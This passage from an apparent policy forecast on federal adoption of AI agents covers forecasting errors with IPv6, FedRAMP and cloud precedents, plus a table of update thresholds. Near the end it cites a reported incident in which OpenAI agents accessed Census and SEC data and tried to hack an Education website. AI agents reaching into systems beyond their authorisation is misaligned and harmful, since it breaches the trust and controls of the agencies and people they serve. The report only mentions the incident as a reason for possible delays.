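Mixing different measures in one trend is an easy error to make, but it is also easy to spot. The signs are percentages with different denominators, or a jump in a year when little happened. For example, the 20% figure for IPv6 in 2012 was the share of public domains where the protocol worked, while the 20% target for 2023 was the share of equipment that had stopped using IPv4. A forecaster who joined the two would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed in 11 years. In Federal News Network's coverage of the 2020 order, Maria Roat of OMB described running on IPv6 alone as a multi-year effort that would need finance and other officials as well as technology chiefs.

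Choosing too late a start date for cloud adoption makes it look faster than it was. If a forecaster counts from June 2012, when FedRAMP opened, and then applies that interval to AI from ChatGPT's release, the 11% milestone for AI falls in September 2029 instead of July 2035. A forecaster can spot this error by checking whether one start date marks a government's readiness and the other marks a product's release.

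A third error is to treat the time one office spends on a file as the applicant's total wait. FedRAMP (2025) reported in December that it was beating its 30-day target for traditional applications, but that target covers only the final review. Forecasters who make this error usually cite a service target and leave out the time applications spend in the queue.

Forecasting from one precedent produces a range that is too narrow. In the same decade of cloud buying, the CIA had a working top-secret cloud 25 months after bids closed, while the Pentagon took 63 months to sign a department-wide contract. Either case would look like solid evidence on its own. A forecast based on only one tends not to explain why the other went differently, so it is worth asking for that explanation.

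### What should move the dates

A forecast like this is useful only if the forecaster updates it. The thresholds below are judgements, set in advance so that the forecaster cannot explain away an inconvenient result. All but one change a single stage or add a pause, and the resulting dates keep the other stages at their central values. The exception is that if no agent has been reported by the end of 2028, every stage of the agent forecast moves to the high column. The agent dates apply to an agency that can keep its old system.

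| Observation | Threshold | Effect on the central date |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies' fiscal 2028 budget requests | Fewer than six of the 24 largest ask for money to connect agents to records | Agents: June 2030 |
| FedRAMP's Class D for the most sensitive unclassified systems | Not open to all vendors by 11 June 2027 | Agents: March 2030 |
| OMB's next AI inventory | More than half of last year's pilots now in full operation | Agents: August 2029 |
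| Same inventory | Fewer than a fifth in full operation | Agents: May 2030 |
| A government-wide order to suspend agents | Lasts more than a month | Agents: about November 2030 |
| Civilian agencies reporting an agent that changes core records | None of the large ones by the end of 2028 | Agents: use the high column, June 2032 |
| Amazon's construction | No ground broken by June 2027 | Dedicated computing: April 2031 |

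The Class D threshold comes from a possible gap in the approval routes. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, lists 11 June 2027 in *FedRAMP 20x Reshapes Federal Cloud Certification* as the day FedRAMP plans to stop taking new applications under the traditional process. In 2025 FedRAMP planned to start piloting the replacement for high-impact systems by September 2026, but in mid-October it was still asking for comments on the pilot's requirements. It also began fiscal 2026 with nearly ten unfilled staff posts and called hiring its biggest risk. If Class D is not open by June 2027, a vendor without a high-impact approval will have no way to apply for one.

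An incident like the one reported in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) could make officials slower to approve agents, or lead to a suspension. A year's delay is a rough allowance for a pause, new rules and a restart. The Defense Department's IPv6 record suggests a year may be too short, since roughly seven years passed between the end of its second attempt and the start of its third.

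FedRAMP no longer publishes how often agencies reuse existing approvals. That figure, which was 350 in fiscal 2025, would have been a good baseline for how fast approved AI services spread from one agency to the next. OMB could supply a better indicator by putting permanent identifiers in its next inventory, which would let forecasters measure the trial stage instead of guessing about it.
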